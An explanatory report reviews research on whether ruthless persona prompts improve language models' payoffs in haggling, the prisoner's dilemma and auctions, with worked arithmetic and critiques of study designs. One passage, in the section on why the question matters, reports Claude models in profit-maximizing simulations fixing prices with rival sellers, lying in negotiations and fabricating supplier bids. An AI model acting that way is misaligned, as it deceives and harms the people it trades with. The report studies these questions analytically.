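# Do ruthless personas make language models better players? Evidence from negotiation, the prisoner's dilemma and auctions

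## The question and the games

A persona prompt is an instruction to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to play a particular character. Many people ask for a patient tutor or a senior lawyer. Researchers who study bargaining and other strategic games have tried selfish, competitive, cunning and cutthroat characters, which this report calls ruthless personas. They want to know whether a model playing such a character ends up with more money than the same model without it.

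Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, had pairs of models haggle over the price of one item, using an invented currency called the ZUP. The item cost the seller 40 ZUP to make, the buyer would pay at most 60, and neither knew the other's figure. In one sample exchange, the buyer's instructions begin "You are a cutthroat negotiator". The seller, whose character begs and pleads, asked for 80. The buyer offered 40 and added, "This is business, not charity." Near the end, the seller, "on the verge of tears", lowered the price to 50, and the buyer accepted.

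Despite its ruthless talk, the buyer paid 50, the price two polite strangers would have reached by splitting the difference between 40 and 60. Against such a theatrical seller, the same model without the character might have paid 55 or 45, so one transcript can't show whether the character helped. To find out, one needs to compare it with the same model playing the same game without the character (the baseline), over many haggles, including those that end without a sale.

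### How a model comes to play a character

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), written $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. Software generates a reply one token at a time by drawing a token from that distribution, appending it to the text and running the model again.

Winning is not part of this procedure, but the training text is full of people who want to win. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and David protects his ambitions by giving her a lukewarm reference. To continue a passage like that sensibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

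Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, based their account of chatbots on this ability. The text at the top of a conversation sets a scene and describes one of the speakers, so the most plausible continuation is what a person of that description would say. The model can draw on examples from the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in its training set. They add that comparing the model to an actor who has studied a part is slightly wrong, and use the game of twenty questions to explain why. If a user asks a model to think of an object, questions it and then gives up, the model will name something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never picked one. By the same reasoning, a "cutthroat" buyer need not have a plan or a walk-away price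 when the haggling starts, and may produce both as it goes.

The description usually sits in the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model's deployer places before the conversation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). In the system prompt, Anthropic told the model that it owned a vending machine and that its task was to make profits from it. A persona prompt may be only one sentence in such a block.

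Commercial models also go through post-training, in which developers adjust the model until its replies suit a helpful assistant. Shanahan and his coauthors wrote about base models, which have had no post-training, and left open how well the role-play picture holds after it. Marks and his coauthors argue that the assistant is itself a character, which post-training selects from the existing repertoire and refines. If so, a model without a persona prompt is still playing a rather obliging character. A ruthless persona has to displace that character or work through it, so the choice of baseline needs some care. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024), which tested GPT-3.5, used three neutral versions: "You are a participant in a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant", and a blank.

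Expert personas, such as "you are an expert in math", have been studied for longer than ruthless ones, with mixed results. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles, and found small differences in overall quality but large differences in how the answers read. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models and found that every version of the expert persona lowered scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test, while long personas helped in five of eight categories of open-ended task. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in the description could lower a model's performance by almost 30 percentage points.

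I wouldn't carry any of this straight over to haggling.

A knowledge question tests only whether a model can produce the right answer, but a model's result in a negotiation also depends on how much it asks for.

### Why the question matters

People already use language models to buy, sell and set prices, and whoever writes the instructions has to decide whether to make the model ruthless. A persona that only makes the model sound fierce would spoil deals without gaining its user anything, while one that extracts more from deals would be a problem for everyone who trades with it.

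The case for doubt starts from Steven Byrnes's claim, in *Foom & Doom 2*, that today's language models owe their competence largely to imitative learning. If so, a maximizer is one of many characters a model can imitate, and its skill is limited by the model's own ability and by how people write such characters. A model that can't work out a good counteroffer can't write one for a tycoon either. Novelists write tycoons to be vivid and don't have to test whether the haggling would work. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares models to an accomplished actor who can play a gangster, but someone who plays a gangster convincingly may be a hopeless thief. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, add that models fail to imitate agents who relied on information the model can't see. For example, a trader may walk out because he has a better offer,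 and a model can copy the walking out without having such an offer.

However, Marks and his coauthors describe the simulation of characters as a flexible "meta-agency". A model that learns to predict many agents with many aims acquires mechanisms that a prompt can direct toward a particular aim. They also note that a base model able to write good code often writes mediocre code because that is the likelier continuation. A persona might similarly bring out bargaining skill that an obliging assistant leaves unused. Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize profits in a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. Claude Opus 5 later fabricated supplier bids and finished a simulated year of vending with a record average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). But both models had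 a profit goal, which is different from a ruthless character.

### Three games

**Haggling.** The seller's cost of 40 and the buyer's limit of 60 are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. The gap between them, 20, is the surplus. At a price $p$ the seller gains $p - 40$ and the buyer gains $60 - p$, which add up to 20. A price of 50 gives each side 10, and a price of 44 gives the buyer 16 and the seller 4. In the version that Jeon and his coauthors used, the seller makes the opening offer, and each player in turn may propose a price, accept the last one, or reject it and end the game. If there is no agreement after ten turns, the game ends and neither side gains anything. A buyer who pushes the price down from 50 to 44 gains 6 more, but loses 10 if the pushing prevents a deal that would have closed at 50. The buyer's average gain over many games therefore depends on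 how often deals close as well as on the price.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the play that earns the most against a given opponent. In a single round, the best response is always to defect, since defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

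When the game is repeated, the best strategy depends on the opponent. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Over six rounds against it, constant defection earns 5 once and then 1 five times, for a total of 10, while constant cooperation earns 18. The best response is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate, which earns 20. Against an opponent who always cooperates, constant defection is the best response and earns 30. A ruthless persona that always defects therefore plays perfectly against the constant cooperator but earns only half of what it could against tit-for-tat.

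**A sealed-bid auction.** Each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. Suppose the item is worth 100 to a bidder. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so against a rival's bid of 70 a bid of 71 earns 29, a bid of 95 earns 5, and a bid of 60 earns nothing. The bidder doesn't know the rival's bid, of course. If that bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b/100$ and earns $100 - b$ when it wins, for an average gain of

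$$\frac{b(100-b)}{100}.$$

A bid of 50 earns the most on average, at 25. A bid of 80 wins far more auctions but earns an average of 16.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid instead. Bidding 100 is then a best response to any rival bid. Bidding higher changes the result only when the rival has bid more than 100, and the bidder then wins at a loss. For example, a bidder who bids 120 against a rival's 110 pays 110 for an item worth 100 to them and loses 10. Bidding lower never reduces the price and sometimes loses an auction the bidder could have won at a profit.

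Ruthlessness leads to different kinds of moves across these games. A greedy negotiator holds out for a better price. In an auction, a character who can't bear to lose will bid high and overpay. One who loves money should bid less than the item is worth to it if the auction is first-price, and exactly what it's worth if the auction is second-price.

### Character, goal and tactic

A prompt can give a model a character ("Be ruthless"), a goal ("Maximize your profit") or a tactic ("Open low, concede slowly"). People often treat these as the same thing, and a single prompt may contain all three, but they differ in how much they leave the model to work out.

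A model given only a character has to infer what such a person wants and how he would get it. A goal specifies what to aim for but leaves the method open. The exact wording of the goal matters, because a strategy that beats the other player can earn less than one that doesn't. Constant defection against tit-for-tat wins the six-round match by 10 to 5, but earns 8 less than constant cooperation would have. A tactic specifies the moves, and it may be a bad one. A buyer who opens at 42 and raises its offer by 1 each turn reaches only 46 by the last of its five turns. If the seller won't go below 48, there is no deal, and the buyer loses a gain of 12 by conceding too slowly.

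The cutthroat prompt mixes all of these: a temperament ("thrives on competition"), an instruction to push aggressively, and a goal of spending as little as possible. If a buyer with this prompt pays less than the baseline buyer, any of the three parts could be the reason. Phelps and Russell separated them better. They deliberately left the game's payoffs out of their role prompts, such as "a ruthless equities trader who prioritizes personal gain". In the rules of their prisoner's dilemma, they told every player, including those in the control group, that "the object is to earn as much money as possible". A difference between the groups therefore reflects what the character adds to that shared goal. The separation isn't perfect, since a phrase like "prioritizes personal gain" partly states a goal.

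These parts can conflict, as they did for the pleading seller in the haggle over 50 ZUP. Its persona prompt told it to beg to lower the amount it had to spend, which is a buyer's aim, while a separate line gave it the goal of selling for ZUP. The model begged, as its persona required, and asked for 80 ZUP.

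## Telling better play from a harsher tone

A persona prompt can change how a model talks, what it offers and how much money it ends up with, and any one of these can change without the others. The buyer who said that business isn't charity, for example, still paid 50. To tell whether the persona helped, researchers have to record all three separately.

### What to measure

Tone is the easiest part to measure. Human raters or a second language model can score each message for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness in pursuing one's own interest), two traits that *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes to vary in negotiation experiments. Separate scores help because a cutthroat persona might make a model ruder without making it push harder. Word counts are cruder but easy to compute. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), a study of emotions in negotiation, compares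 the average length of buyers' and sellers' messages.

A model's moves are its opening offer, the size and timing of its concessions or, in the prisoner's dilemma, how often it defects. Harder moves aren't always better. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) scored how rigidly people and models held their positions in a bargaining game where the seller's reservation price was $225,000. People scored between 0.64 and 0.72 and settled at $230,000, the middle of the range. GPT-4o-mini was more rigid as a seller, at 0.74, but its deals tended toward $225,000, where the seller gains nothing.

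That leaves the money. If a failed negotiation is worth zero, then

$$\text{expected payoff} = \text{deal rate} \times \text{average gain given a deal}.$$

Suppose a model is selling an item that costs 40 ZUP to make. With a neutral prompt, it sells at 50 in 90% of negotiations, so its average profit is 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 ZUP. With a ruthless persona, it earns 4 more per deal by selling at 54, but it closes only 60% of negotiations, so its average profit falls to 0.6 × 14 = 8.4. To earn more than the neutral prompt at that price, it would need to close more than 9.0/14, or about 64%, of negotiations.

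The result also depends on what the seller gets when a deal fails. Suppose a seller who fails to reach a deal can always sell to a dealer for 44, a gain of 4. The neutral seller's average gain rises to 9.4, and the ruthless seller's rises more, to 10.0, because it sells to the dealer four times as often. With these numbers, the ruthless seller does better on average whenever selling to the dealer brings a gain of more than 2.

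A comparison with the baseline shows whether the persona improved the model's play, but not how much room there was to improve. Measuring that requires knowing the best response to the opponent. Against a known strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, such as tit-for-tat, one can work it out by hand. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the calculation possible for haggling by using a program as the opponent. The tested model can't see the program's reservation price, urgency or bargaining stance, but the researchers know its rules and can compute the policy that earns the most against it on average.

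Thirteen models each played 1,800 price negotiations. In a third of these, no price suited both sides and the right move was to walk away, so those were scored separately. In the rest, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the deals and Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3%, but Doubao took 52% of the surplus when it closed and Claude took 70%. GLM-5.1 took the most per deal, 72%, but closed only 95%, so it ended up level with Claude at 69% of the surplus on offer. Even Claude earned only about 76% of what the computed policy earned, so scores had room to rise if a persona improved the bargaining.

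### Four possible results

If a persona makes the seller's messages harsher but leaves its offers, deal rate and payoff unchanged, it has changed only the writing. Researchers should measure the payoff even when the offers are the same, because a harsh message can still influence the other side. In Zhang and colleagues' price negotiations, the program chose its price first and a language model then put it into words. All 13 tested models took a smaller share of the surplus when those words reflected the program's real mood and stance than when they were muted. The loss ranged from about 1 to 6 percentage points.

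The seller who asks for 54 is an example of the persona changing the model's moves, not just its tone, without raising its payoff, because the failed deals cancel out what it gains on the others. Both this result and a change in tone alone count as performed maximization, in which the model talks or acts like someone out to win but earns no more than the baseline. The persona can still hurt the buyer. If the buyer's limit is 60, the buyer's average gain falls from 9.0 with the neutral seller to 3.6 with the ruthless one.

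A persona may also raise the payoff only against soft opponents. *Personality engineering with AI agents* cites a similar result in people, from an experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which anger drew concessions only from counterparts who had poor alternatives. The value of such a persona depends on what share of its user's opponents are soft. If it gains 3 ZUP per haggle against soft opponents and loses 2 against firm ones, it raises the average payoff only when more than 40% of opponents are soft.

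If the payoff rises against every opponent, soft and firm, the model has shown effective maximization in the full sense. A further test would have to establish whether the character caused the increase, or a goal or tactic in the same prompt. Such a result also has limited generality. Two neutral players who close 90% of their deals at 50 already average 9.0 each out of a possible 10, so two ruthless players who meet each other can't both do much better.

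### Common errors

Win rate alone would be misleading because it would make the ruthless 54-ZUP seller look excellent. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) defines a win as ending with more than the other player, leaves out draws, and reports the win rate next to the payoffs. The ruthless seller wins every deal it closes, by 14 to 6, and its failed deals count as draws, so they are left out. The neutral seller never wins because it splits the surplus evenly.

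Prices averaged over completed deals have a similar fault. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, compared two kinds of buyer across a range of consumer goods. One was a model that reasons before each offer. The other followed a fixed schedule, raising its offers steadily from 50% to 100% of its budget. The schedule is a tactic with no persona, but it is about as stubborn as a ruthless persona might be.

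| Buyer model | Method | Deal rate | Average price of completed deals ($) | Average profit per attempt ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Reasoning | 99.6% | 278.6 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | Fixed schedule | 50.4% | 184.7 | 25.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reasoning | 100% | 286.7 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed schedule | 12.2% | 176.3 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reasoning | 99.8% | 295.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed schedule | 67.1% | 218.0 | 40.6 |

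The schedule led to much better prices in all three models. But profit per attempt, with failed deals counted as zero, rose only slightly for GPT-5.1, fell by more than half for DeepSeek and rose more than sixfold for Claude.

The average prices are also misleading because they depend on which goods were traded. Dividing profit per attempt by the deal rate shows that GPT-5.1 made about $23 on each completed deal with reasoning and $50 with the schedule. Profit per deal rose by only $27, while the average price fell by $94. The rest of the fall must be because the deals completed under the rigid schedule tended to be for cheaper items. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests models on running an online business, includes a measure that scores a failed deal as zero. It found that the models that took the most per deal also sometimes held out until the talks collapsed.

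Some experiments lack a neutral baseline. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma received one line, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". This design can show that the two characters play differently, but the difference might come entirely from the cooperative one. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), which tested cooperative, neutral and headstrong buyers, shows how much a baseline can matter. In English, cooperative buyers reached agreement 98.6% of the time, while the overall rate was 52.5%, so the neutral and headstrong buyers together averaged only about 29%. Even if the headstrong buyers had never closed a deal, the neutral ones could have closed at most about 60%. A researcher who compared only headstrong with cooperative buyers would have blamed the headstrong character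 for many failures that neutral buyers also had.

A seller can look like a better negotiator just because the asking price was higher. When Oh and colleagues had a seller list a camera at $550, a buyer run by Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $444.60 on average, compared with $432.10 when the seller listed it at $520. The experimenters had chosen both asking prices. If a persona chooses its own asking price, a high one is a legitimate part of its play. Otherwise, the comparison has to hold the asking price fixed, a difficulty that also came up in Project Deal, Anthropic's market with real goods.

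A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the persona had no effect. Suppose a researcher runs 100 haggles with each of the two sellers from the worked example. The true difference in earnings is 0.6 ZUP per haggle, but failed deals make earnings so uneven that the margin of error on the difference is about 1.5. The researcher would most likely find no significant difference, and the data might be consistent with anything from a loss of 2.1 per haggle to a gain of 0.9. Reducing the margin to 0.6 would take about 600 haggles per seller.

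Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, tested 16 personas on GPT-4.1. Raising the chance of another round from 10% to 90%, which should make cooperation more attractive, raised first-round cooperation by about 8 percentage points. With six games per persona in each condition, the 95% interval ran from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 33, so Nakajima doesn't treat the small estimate as evidence that the players ignored the change.

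### When the layout of the prompt changes the play

A study can avoid all these errors and still measure something other than the character. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argued in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers should vary a simulation's incidental details before trusting its results, and reported first findings from a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same four researchers followed it with a fuller study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026). Both papers use the same simulation settings, so their agreement isn't an independent replication.

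The game lasted ten rounds, with the payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0 given earlier. Each model played four simple programs (tit-for-tat, random play, constant cooperation and constant defection) and also a copy of itself, with 30 runs per condition. The persona was a mildly ruthless one, "a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" who looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behavior. The researchers left the payoffs alone and changed three things, one at a time:

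- the format of the persona, which they wrote as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table
- the wording of the rules, which used the standard labels, moral language ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or the language of risk
- the format of the memory, which presented past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics.

The table below gives the largest difference between any two versions when each model played its copy. The first figure is the difference in cooperation, in percentage points, and the second is the difference in average payoff per round.

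| Model | Persona format | Wording of the rules | Memory format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2; 1.48 | 19.3; 0.42 | 6.2; 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7; 1.49 | 3.3; 0.09 | 2.7; 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0; 0.79 | 9.0; 0.19 | 13.8; 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7; 0.14 | 8.8; 0.15 | 1.0; 0.01 |

Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written as a paragraph and in 23.0% when it was a bulleted list. Mutual cooperation yields 3 per round, so the list roughly halved earnings, even though the persona's stated aim was to maximize them. The wording also differed slightly. The list gave "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, while the paragraph mentioned staying competitive at the end of a longer sentence, so some of the effect may come from emphasis.

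The results with the table format show how much the opponent matters. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more per round with the table than with the paragraph when it played the program that always cooperates. Against that program, constant defection earns 5 per round and constant cooperation earns 3, so GPT-5.2 must have defected in practically every round with the table, which is the best response, and in practically none with the paragraph. Yet when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other with the table, they cooperated about 97% of the time. The players have no history in the first round, so the opponent's behavior can't explain why the model opened so differently, and presumably something else in the prompts does.

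GPT-5.2's baseline cooperation also differed between tests. With the paragraph persona, it cooperated in 98.2% of rounds in the test of persona formats. In the test of moral wording, it had the same persona but can't have cooperated in more than 81% of rounds under the standard labels, because moral wording raised its cooperation by 19.3 points. Either some other detail of the set-up differed or the results drifted between batches, and a shift of that size could easily hide or imitate the effect of a persona.

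Memory format mattered least in most models, but sorting results by statistical significance can be misleading because, as Ye and colleagues write, "null tests do not establish robustness". Gemini's shift of 13.8 points wasn't significant, while GPT-5.2's shift of 6.2 points was, because Gemini's play varied more from run to run.

Nakajima found a similar sensitivity in GPT-4.1 without any persona. Replacing one sentence of the rules and moving it elsewhere in the prompt raised cooperation from 0 in 40 to 37 in 40. The gap between the eight personas designed to favor cooperation and the eight designed to favor defection was smaller, at 51 to 72 percentage points depending on the condition. Comparing one wording of a ruthless persona with one wording of the baseline therefore gives only weak evidence about the character's effect. A stronger test would be to write both in several ways, with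 matching layouts, and check whether the difference in payoff remains.

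## How a persona description becomes a move

A model with a "cutthroat" persona has to turn that character into priorities for the game at hand and then find a move that serves them, because the description doesn't specify whether a buyer should open at 42 or at 48. The model can fail at either step and still sound in character. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, Claude faithfully haggled as a cowboy, but that persona didn't determine what price to propose.

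### From a description to a strategy

For *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) built PERIL, a game like Risk in which players place armies on a map, attack neighboring regions and win by occupying every region. Before the game, the language model reads a persona and sets about 40 weights between 0 and 100, each for a simple rule such as attacking with at least twice as many units as the defender. A program, rather than the model, then scores the legal moves by these weights and draws one at random, favoring those with higher scores.

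The researchers took 175,000 personas at random from a public collection and had GPT-4o-mini rate each one on five features, including whether the persona was a strategic thinker, had military experience, took risks or seemed likely to do well at PERIL. They kept 50 personas whose ratings differed as much as possible. These included a retired CIA officer, several genealogists, a toddler and a rare species of bird.

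The study tested two ways of turning a persona into weights. In the direct method, the model read the rules and the list of weights and gave a number for each weight. In the other, it answered a personality questionnaire in character, without seeing the weights. One item was "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." Answering "very true" added two points to the totals for five weights, such as the one for placing units away from enemies, and subtracted two points from the totals for five opposite weights. A formula then converted the totals into weights.

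Each method had two runs. In each run, the 50 players played 49 rounds of 25 two-player games, 1,225 in total. TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo in chess, ranked them. The table shows how strongly GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the personas correlated with the final rankings when GPT-4o set the weights. With 50 players, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant.

| Rated feature | Questionnaire, run 1 | Questionnaire, run 2 | Direct, run 1 | Direct, run 2 |
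|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic thinker | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Military experience | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Likely to do well at PERIL | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Risk taker | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The paper's text describes these numbers as correlations with the players' final ratings, but the caption describes them as correlations with the strategy weights. The text must be right, because each of the 40 or so weights has its own correlation with each feature, and the appendix lists those separately.

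The appendix also suggests why the direct method failed. When GPT-4o set the weights directly, it gave strategic thinkers higher values on nearly all of them, often with correlations around 0.5. But the program chooses moves by their relative scores, so raising all the weights together changes little. With the questionnaire, the same trait raised some weights and lowered others. It correlated at 0.82 with the weight for moving units next to an enemy and at −0.73 with the weight for moving them to well-connected regions. The questionnaire therefore gave players different priorities, and those differences affected who won.

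The direct weights made some players reliably better than others. The correlation between finishing orders in the two runs was 0.52 for GPT-4o's direct players, compared with 0.28 for its questionnaire players. But the order had little to do with the characters. In one set of direct weights from Llama 3, a newly promoted major general finished last in the first run and third from last in the second, while a young child who visits a shop every day for Kinder Eggs won the second run.

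Licato and colleagues conclude that asking a model to act as a persona may not be enough to change its decisions realistically, and that a questionnaire can help. But some of the strategic knowledge came from the researchers, who decided which answers should raise which weights. Every player also had a persona, so the correlation may come from poor players as much as from good ones. In GPT-4o's first questionnaire run, a geopolitical strategist came first with a rating of 28.1, just ahead of a land-use agency at 27.9. A child laughing at a street performer came last at 18.6, well below the next-worst player at 21.7. The child persona may have made play worse without the strategist persona making it any better.

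None of the five features measured ruthlessness. Risk taking, probably the closest, predicted performance in only one of the two sets of questionnaire weights from Mistral Small, and in none from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Llama 4. The direct method is closer to writing "be ruthless" in a prompt, although a model that plays the game itself can look at the board before each move.

A model that considers the board can still choose a bad move. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested six models, including DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 480 positions from the board game Ludo. Without a persona, each model matched the move recommended by a look-ahead search program in only 40% to 46% of positions. Adding a story about a grudge shifted the models' choices, even though the boards and the program's recommended moves stayed the same. A persona may likewise change which move a model picks without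 making it better at finding good ones.

### When the role outweighs the payoffs

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested whether a model plays well in any role when the prompt states the exact payoff of each move. They used four fairly small open models: Qwen2.5 in two sizes (7 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each game, one model played four roles separately. An industrialist chose whether to pollute, a government whether to regulate, an activist whether to campaign, and a citizen whether to buy cheap or green products. Each player chose once, without seeing the others' choices.

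The researchers checked whether the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player could get a higher payoff by changing only its own move. In 41 of the 53 scenarios, everyone taking the green option was an equilibrium. In the other 12, there was an equilibrium in which the industrialist polluted and the government, activist and citizen did nothing to stop it. In one of these, set in a debt crisis, the industrialist's payoff was between 9.5 and 15 for polluting and at most 3 for clean production, whatever the others did.

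Each scenario ran five times with and without personas, and with the payoffs shown or hidden. These are the shares of games that reached equilibrium when the players could see the payoffs:

| Model | Green scenarios, persona | Green scenarios, no persona | Polluting scenarios, persona | Polluting scenarios, no persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.6% | 16.6% | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% | 52.7% | 0% | 65% |
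| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 93.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.2% | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |

When the models had personas and could see the payoffs, none of them reached the polluting equilibrium. Without personas, both Qwen models reached it far more often, but only when they could see the payoffs. When the payoffs were hidden, Qwen2.5-7B reached it in 6.7% of games with or without personas, and the other models never did.

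Manoranjan and Gaikwad take this as evidence that a role can override incentives. The green scenarios complicate that reading. In those scenarios, the green option was also the equilibrium. Without a persona, Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 96.1% of games when the payoffs were hidden but only 16.6% when they were visible, so it wasn't simply choosing by payoff. With visible payoffs, the personas helped all four models reach the green equilibrium.

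The zeros are also weak evidence about individual players, because a game counted only if all four made the right choice. If each had done so 80% of the time, independently of the others, they would have reached equilibrium in only 41% of games. One of the four was an activist, who would have had to stay silent despite a persona that called for building pressure for "ambitious climate action". In the polluting scenarios, models with personas chose the green action in 20% to 59% of cases, so many individual choices did follow the payoffs. In one sample answer, Qwen2.5-7B as the industrialist chose to pollute and cited the payoffs of 15 and 14.

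The baseline is also a problem. Players without a persona were told to choose "based on the payoff information provided", while the persona prompts described a role and its motives. Removing the persona therefore also added an instruction to use the payoffs, and either change could have affected the Qwen models' choices.

The industrialist wasn't ruthless either, since its persona was "balancing profits and public scrutiny". When Qwen2.5-7B chose clean production with the payoffs hidden, its output gave the reason that an industrialist must balance profit with sustainability, which is a reasonable reading of the description. One of seven alternative wordings made the industrialist a profit-maximizing executive who sees regulation as a threat, and another told every player to maximize its payoff and use the persona only for style. Separate results for these two wordings would have been the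 most useful for judging ruthless personas, but the researchers report only how much outcomes varied across all seven, with an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario.

The players' explanations did not reliably indicate how they would play. Llama and Mistral often used terms such as "payoff" and "best response" when they could see the payoffs, but they never reached the polluting equilibrium. Characters who sound selfish may also keep cooperating in repeated games. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) tested 20 personas, some of them selfish, and found that both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds.

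### Changing the model from the inside

A prompt gives a model a trait indirectly. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) instead changed the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. An activation vector is a direction in these numbers associated with a trait. To find one for altruism, they had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be self-interested. At each of the 28 layers, they subtracted the average activations for the self-interested answers from the average for the altruistic ones to get a vector $x$. They used the vector from layer 20.

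While the model played a game, they added a multiple of this vector to the layer's activations $a$:

$$\tilde{a} = a + \beta x$$

A positive $\beta$ pushes the model toward altruism and a negative one pushes it away, with no change to the prompt.

In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without the steering vector and up to $55 with it at $\beta = 3$, so the vector changed the model's decision as well as its wording. With the vector, the model also offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

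Making the model more selfish, as a ruthless persona is meant to do, worked much less well. The unsteered model gave away $15 in the dictator game, where a player who cares only about money gives nothing, so it had room to become more selfish. Subtracting the vector reduced its gifts slightly down to $\beta = -2$, but beyond that they began to rise again. Self-interested prompts also had little effect. Responses to them looked largely like responses to no instructions, both in their activations and in GPT-4.1-mini's altruism ratings. The model may already be about as selfish as such instructions can make it, or selfishness may lie along a different direction from a lack of altruism. Sun and Zhang leave both possibilities open. Either way, we can't assume that because one persona makes a model kinder, the opposite persona will make it greedier.

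The model's language changed more smoothly than its choices. In the dictator game, it used the word "utility" 0.2 times per response without steering and 1.5 times at $\beta = -3$, where its gifts were already rising again. This looks like performed maximization, since the model talked more about self-interest without a matching gain, although the cause here was altered activations rather than a prompt.

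Sun and Zhang found clearer gaps between the model's words and its choices in other games. In one, the model had cost another player $100 and decided how much to pay in compensation. Between $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 5$, its altruism rating tripled, but the payment rose by only 50%. With a separate vector for forgiveness, words and choices moved in opposite directions. The model could invest money with a partner who had earlier kept everything. Under strong steering, it wrote about "rebuilding confidence" but sent around $30, less than it had sent without steering. The GPT-4.1-mini judge rated these responses as highly forgiving.

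A good negotiator also needs to predict what the other side will accept. Sun and Zhang built further vectors for what the model expects of others, and found that these shifted its predictions more than the vectors for its own behavior did. A persona might therefore make a model greedier without changing its estimate of the opponent, or make it suspicious without making it greedier. A buyer who wrongly expects every seller to concede will hold out too long. These results come from one small model in mostly one-shot games, and very strong steering made its answers less coherent, so the size of the effects may not carry over to larger models.

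### Wording and concessions

Haggling gives a persona more room to show in the wording. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) measured both wording and concessions in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*. They gave an unnamed model the same personality prompts in four settings, including small talk and a dispute in which a buyer wanted a refund and a seller wanted a bad review removed. The prompt closest to a ruthless persona was for low agreeableness, which made the buyer "critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious, hostile". The seller had no personality prompt.

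The hostile character used less than half as much positive language as the kind one, measured by word count, and the gap was almost the same in small talk and in the dispute. But when a language model rated the speakers' personalities from whole conversations, the ratings differed less between personas in the dispute than in small talk. A researcher relying on those ratings might have concluded that the personas mattered less once there was something to bargain over.

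All buyers began by asking for a full refund. By the last turns, the kind buyer had given up more than 40% of it. The hostile buyer's concessions stayed below 10% for most of the conversation, as did those of a buyer whose prompt described it as anxious, moody and insecure. A model can be just as stubborn when it plays a nervous character as when it plays a hostile one, so firmness is weak evidence that it has adopted a ruthless strategy.

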